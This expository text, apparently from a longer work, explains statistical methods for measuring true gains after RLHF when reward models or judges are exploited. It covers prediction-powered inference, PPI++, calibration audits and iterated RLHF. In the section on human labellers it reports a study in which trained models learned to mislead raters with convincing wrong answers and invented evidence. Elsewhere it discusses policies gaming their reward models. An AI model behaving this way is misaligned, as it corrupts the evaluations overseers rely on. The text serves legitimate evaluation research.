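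The evaluator must also be able to detect differences in quality. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on sets of eight translations of the same text, drawn from the systems in the 2025 competition. Random choice would find the translation that people rated best 12.5% of the time. Six trained metrics found it between 11% and 18% of the time. Two recent language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the translations in pairs and found it about 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Human ratings are noisy, so even a perfect evaluator would sometimes have missed it. Many of the competing systems had also used metrics to choose their output, which may have removed many of the differences those metrics could detect. When a metric is this close to chance, a flat score is weak evidence about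 whether quality changed.

A second evaluator stays separate from training only while developers keep it out of their decisions. If they use it to filter data, pick a checkpoint or decide when to stop, they also select for its errors. Suppose that, in the normal example, the developer optimises against R₁ at strength 1 and then selects among the outputs by R₂ at strength 0.5. Quality rises by 1.5, but R₂ rises by 2.3, so its inflation grows from 0.3 to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash did well in Wu and colleagues' test, so they used it to choose their final translations. Its scores are therefore no longer a neutral measure of how good those translations are.

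## Gold labels on the trained model's outputs

The argument that the true effect is not identified depends on the assumption that the developer has no gold labels for the trained model's outputs. This assumption is the argument's weakest point, because the developer can buy some. If experts label a random sample of those outputs, the developer can estimate the reward model's average error in that arm and subtract it to remove the bias. This works whether the error came from noise, a change of style or long optimisation against the same reward model.

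### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the reward model scores N of the trained model's outputs, and experts label n more, which the reward model also scores. Chance decides which outputs go to the experts. Since V = R + (V − R) for every output,

E[V | A = 1] = E[R | A = 1] + E[V − R | A = 1].

The N scores estimate the first term and the labelled outputs estimate the second, the mean residual. Adding the two gives

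**estimated quality = mean score of the N outputs + mean of (V − R) over the n labelled outputs.**

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method, often shortened to PPI, and extended it to medians and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians already knew the version for means as the difference estimator.

In the ten-point example from the first section, the trained model's outputs scored 7.2 on average. Experts would rate a random sample of them about 1.2 points lower, which gives an estimate of 6.0. The reference model's outputs scored 6.0, and the same procedure lowers that by 0.5 to 5.5. The estimated gain is therefore 0.5, which is the true gain, rather than the reported 1.2.

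The method works without a model of the error, provided that the labelled and scored outputs come from the same distribution and the reward model was not fitted to the labels used for the correction. For pass/fail judges, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the estimate is unbiased at every sample size, whatever the judge's error rates.

Its variance is

Var(R)/N + Var(V − R)/n,

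and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Scores are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. Labels alone would give a variance of Var(V)/n, which means that the scores help only if the residuals vary less than quality does. In the normal example, after optimisation at s = 1, both have variance 1, and a million scores would add nothing to the labels. With a noisier reward model, the developer would do better to ignore the scores.

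### PPI++: deciding how much to use the scores

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the scores an adjustable weight λ:

estimated quality = mean label + λ × (mean score of the N outputs − mean score of the n labelled outputs).

Both means in the bracket estimate the same number, so the bracket averages zero, and the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 gives the labels alone. The variance is

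[Var(V) − 2λ Cov(V, R) + λ² Var(R)]/n + λ² Var(R)/N.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight,

λ* = Cov(V, R) / [(1 + n/N) Var(R)],

and substituting this back gives the smallest variance,

[Var(V)/n] × [1 − corr²/(1 + n/N)],

where corr is the correlation between score and quality within the arm. (Under classical error, corr² is the reliability.) When N is much larger than n, this is the variance that n/(1 − corr²) labels would give without any reward model.

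| Correlation of score and quality in the arm | What 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

A reward model therefore has to be very good to save much labelling. These figures also assume unlimited scored outputs. With 4,000 scored outputs and a correlation of 0.7, 400 labels are worth about 720.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic ran simulations in which quality had a standard deviation of 1 and the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. The tuned method was essentially never worse than either PPI or labels alone, and it clearly beat both at the middle noise level, which matches the normal example. By the formulas above, 400 labels with tuning are worth 800 at the middle noise level and 500 at the highest. Without tuning, they are worth 400 and only 100, respectively.

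In practice the developer estimates λ from the same labelled outputs. This makes no difference in large samples, but with a few dozen labels the resulting estimate is only approximately unbiased. For pass/fail outcomes, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the tuned method has the smallest variance possible in large samples without further assumptions. For continuous scores, a curve that predicts quality from the score can do better than a single weight.

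### The labels make the estimate valid

The earlier rare-exploit example shows how little the method relies on the reward model. At s = 1.25, 45% of the trained model's outputs were exploits that scored 6 but had a quality of −2. The table shows each method's expected estimate for the trained model, with 400 labels and a very large number of scores.

| Method | Estimated average quality (truth: −0.22) |
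|---|---|
| Mean score, no labels | 3.40 |
| Labels alone | −0.22 ± 0.17 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | −0.22 ± 0.39 |
| PPI++ (λ = −0.53) | −0.22 ± 0.12 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.97 among the reference model's outputs but −0.74 among the trained model's, because the trained model's worst responses get the highest scores. PPI++ therefore gives the scores a negative weight, and the corrupted reward model still more than doubles the effective number of gold labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) restricts this weight, λ, to between 0 and 1. The best choice here would then be λ = 0, which discards the scores and loses only precision.

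*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states the general principle that poor predictions reduce efficiency but leave validity intact. The same holds when planning a study. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the number of labels needed to detect a given effect, and its formulas reduce to the classical ones when the predictions carry no information. Treating predictions as gold labels makes the planned study too small.

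The method also removes the false gain of 0.10 in the pass/fail example, where training made incorrect answers more convincing. With 200 labels in each arm, PPI++ would estimate the gain at 0 ± 0.08 on average. The 200 labels give as much precision as 320 labels used alone in the reference arm, but only as much as 247 in the trained arm, because the judge is less informative about the model that exploits it.

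When both arms answer the same prompts, the developer can apply the formula to the differences between the two responses. The gain then depends on the correlation between the difference in scores and the difference in quality. If it matched the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data, 400 labelled pairs combined with the reward model would give an estimate about as precise as 431 labelled pairs alone, a gain of only 8%.

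Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports a more favourable case from product search. To estimate the share of relevant products among a search engine's top four results, people labelled 30 queries and Claude 3 Sonnet judged 60,000. Adding the model's judgements lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would give on their own. Using 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well, as the formula predicts once N is a hundred times n. In a live product, 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements were used to rank three versions of a search system, and a later test on customers confirmed the ranking. From Divekar's description, none of those systems had been trained against the judge.

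A random sample can miss rare failures. If 1% of the trained model's outputs are disastrous, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time. The estimate is still right on average over repeated samples, but a developer who draws one sample with no disasters in it will get a confidence interval that is too narrow. To make this less likely, the developer can label high-scoring or odd-looking outputs more often than others, as long as they know each output's chance of selection and weight each label by the inverse of that chance. Labelling only suspicious-looking outputs, without these weights, reintroduces bias.

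### Why labels from the reference arm do not suffice

If the developer uses the PPI++ formula but takes the n labelled outputs from the reference model, the bracket becomes the trained model's mean score minus the reference model's. Its average is then the measured effect instead of zero, so the estimated gain becomes λ times the measured effect. The choice of λ, which did not affect the estimate's average before, now determines the size of the estimated gain.

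Setting λ = 1 gives the uncorrected gain. Tuning λ on the reference outputs gives linear regression calibration, which is correct after pure selection but not after training that also adds flattery or real quality.

Each arm needs its own labels. Pooling labels from both arms and adding one average residual to both means leaves the estimated difference between the arms unchanged, because the residual cancels.

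Landesberg and Narayan measured the error in a calibration when the labelled data differ in quality from the outputs under evaluation. They used 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses in which the first response won about half the time. A calibration fitted to a sample with a 30% win rate underestimated the true rate by 0.14, and one fitted to a sample with a 70% win rate overestimated it by 0.14. Training is meant to change average quality, so a calibration fitted to the reference arm has the same problem even if the judge treats both models alike.

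### Testing whether a calibration transfers

Labelling every new model is a recurring cost. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, tries to reduce it by reusing one calibration wherever a small sample of labels supports this. The procedure has three steps:

1. On one policy's outputs, fit a curve f that predicts the gold label from the judge's score. The curve may never fall as its input rises, and the input can also take account of response length.
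2. Apply f to the scores of every other policy.
3. For each of these policies, label a small random sample and test whether the mean residual, V − f(R), is zero.

A zero mean residual is a weaker condition than surrogacy because errors at different scores may cancel. The estimate of the policy's average quality is unbiased exactly when the mean residual is zero, but even then the calibration may be wrong for particular kinds of prompt or at the top of the score range.

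In their Chatbot Arena test, GPT-4.1-nano judged the five policies. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per response, supplied the gold labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the calibration to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on the other four policies.

| Policy | Difference from the first policy | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | New random seed | No significant departure from zero |
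| Changed prompt | Different system prompt | No significant departure from zero |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | No significant departure from zero |
| Unhelpful | Deliberately poor and confusing answers | −0.31 (p < 0.001) |

The calibrated scores overstated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31, almost a third of the scale. The policy still ranked last, so a developer who wanted only the order of the policies would have made no mistake.

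For the other policies, calibration worked well. Intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while intervals that included the mean residual and allowed for uncertainty in the curve contained it about 95% of the time. Ranking improved less. Raw scores ordered 91% of pairs of policies correctly, and the calibration that used length ordered 94% correctly. With gold labels on 5% of 5,000 prompts, the figure was 99%, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

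None of these policies had been trained against the judge. Changing the seed, the system prompt or the model size does not select for answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, as training against the judge does, so the three passes are weak evidence about a policy trained that way. The unhelpful policy was designed to give poor answers, not to obtain high scores, yet the calibration was badly wrong on its answers. A policy optimised against the judge could produce larger errors. The gold labels also came from a language model made by the same company as the judge, so the residuals would not include any error the two models shared.

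A second experiment found a failure even though it was not designed to produce one. GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to programming problems, and the mean residual against the gold standard, unit tests, was −0.065 (p = 0.006). Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model judge itself without testing the mean residual in this way.

When a policy fails the test, they recommend fitting a new calibration to it or making no claim about its level. They mention adding the mean residual to the estimate as a possible repair, but prefer not to rely on it because it corrects only the average. That correction is enough for a developer who wants to know the average gain. The repaired estimate is prediction-powered inference with f(R) in place of R, and there is a good case for using it even when the policy passes, since passing does not show that the bias is zero.

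### How many labels an audit needs

For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a bias of a given size, the required number of labels is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the residual / bias)².

If the residual has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a bias of 0.2 takes 7.84/0.04 = 196 labels. A bias of 0.5 takes 31 and a bias of 0.1 takes 784. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. With this standard deviation, 50 labels would detect a bias of about 0.4, and 200 would detect a bias of about 0.2. They tested four policies at once and tightened the threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The same correction here raises the 196 labels to about 279 per policy.

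These figures apply when the developer already knows the reference arm's average residual accurately. If both arms need new samples, detecting a differential bias of 0.2 takes about 392 labels per arm.

Large exploits can be found with few gold labels. In the normal example, the run that added flattery has a mean residual of −0.5 after calibration. The residual's standard deviation is 0.71, so 16 labels would probably be enough to detect the problem. The run that added real quality has a mean residual of +0.5, so a few labels are also enough to distinguish two runs with the same distribution of scores.

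Small biases take many gold labels to detect. Even with 196, an audit misses a bias of 0.2 one time in five. If the claimed gain is also 0.2, the whole gain could be bias even when the audit detects none.

### When the labellers are misled too

Prediction-powered inference replaces the reward model's error with the labeller's. If people make larger favourable errors about the trained model, the gold labels are also differentially biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove that bias.

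This is plausible because developers usually train reward models on human judgements, so the models learn some of people's mistakes along with their standards. Labels that share error with the reward model would overstate the gain, as a second evaluator's scores do.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge model outputs from before and after training. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the first against one of two reward models and rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the story available, and 10 students who could program, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from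 before or after training. Untimed readers had determined the correct answers to the questions, and about 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
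| Questions, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed. The last two columns use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it got right. In the terms used for pass/fail judges, the raters' specificity fell by 18 to 24 points. A developer who used the raters' verdicts as gold labels to correct the reward model's scores would still have reported a gain of up to 14 points that was mostly false.

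The raters took as much care with the trained model's outputs as with the original model's. They used the full three minutes on questions in both arms, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Even so, most individual raters did worse on the trained model's outputs. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. Its wrong answers to questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less.

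*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) disputes that this happened under normal training conditions. It reports that the code cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. Under these conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

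The critics reran the question task with the general reward model. With the original set-up, reward again rose without a rise in accuracy, and their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but truncated the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing context therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but the change of model or prompting must also have contributed to the difference in results. In their summary, the critics attribute the exploitation entirely to the missing information, which is more than this comparison supports.

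According to the critique, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators often lack time to check a long source. But their paper does not mention it and presents the training as standard practice.

The critics did not repeat the human study, test the other reward model, or rerun training on the programming task. Their work does not undermine the raters' verdicts as measurements of those particular policies. People approved more wrong answers after training, which is enough to show that the error in human labels can be differential. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens, or how large the effect is, when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. The critics themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

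A developer can reduce the risk by buying fewer but better labels. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. If raters working quickly overrate the trained model by 0.3, the average of 400 labels has a typical error of about 0.30, nearly all of it from bias. The average of 100 careful, unbiased labels has a typical error of 0.10. Careful labeling removes whatever allowed the raters to be fooled, by giving them more time, access to the source or a full set of tests, or by having several experts judge independently. Hiding which model wrote each output is still sensible, but it did not protect these raters.

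### Using the labels to retrain the reward model

Labels on the trained model's outputs are also the best data for improving the reward model, since they cover the mistakes the policy has learned to exploit. Using the same labels for both purposes causes two problems.

The first problem is that a reward model fits its own training labels too well. If it memorised every label, its residual on each labelled output would be zero, so the correction would also be zero and the developer would report the raw mean score. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by dividing the labels into parts. For each part, they train a predictor on the other parts and measure its residuals only on the part left out. This uses every label for both training and correction, and the resulting intervals were consistently more precise than when they set aside a fixed share of the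 labels for training.

Cross-prediction does not address the second problem, which arises when the developer trains the policy again, this time against the new reward model. The new policy produces different outputs. The existing labels are for outputs from the previous policy, which is now the reference arm. Those labels can be used to measure the new reward model's errors on the old outputs, but they provide little information about the errors that the new policy will learn to exploit.

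Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a small reward model on the resulting preferences, then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against that small model.

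In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between the two scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth, and the distributions of the two scores still diverged when the policy moved far enough.

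The two choices that helped most were training each reward model on preferences from all rounds, not just the latest, and restarting the policy from the original model each round. Continuing from the previous policy worked less well because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

The gold standard in this simulation was fixed and correct by definition. Human labellers, however, might become easier to mislead as the rounds go on. The reward model would then learn their new mistakes, and the gap between reward and label could close while true quality stayed the same.

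Each round of training therefore needs a new random sample of labels that isn't used for training or for choosing the policy. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, quality again has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer labels 200 outputs from each. The checkpoint with the highest average label will appear about 0.11 better than it is.
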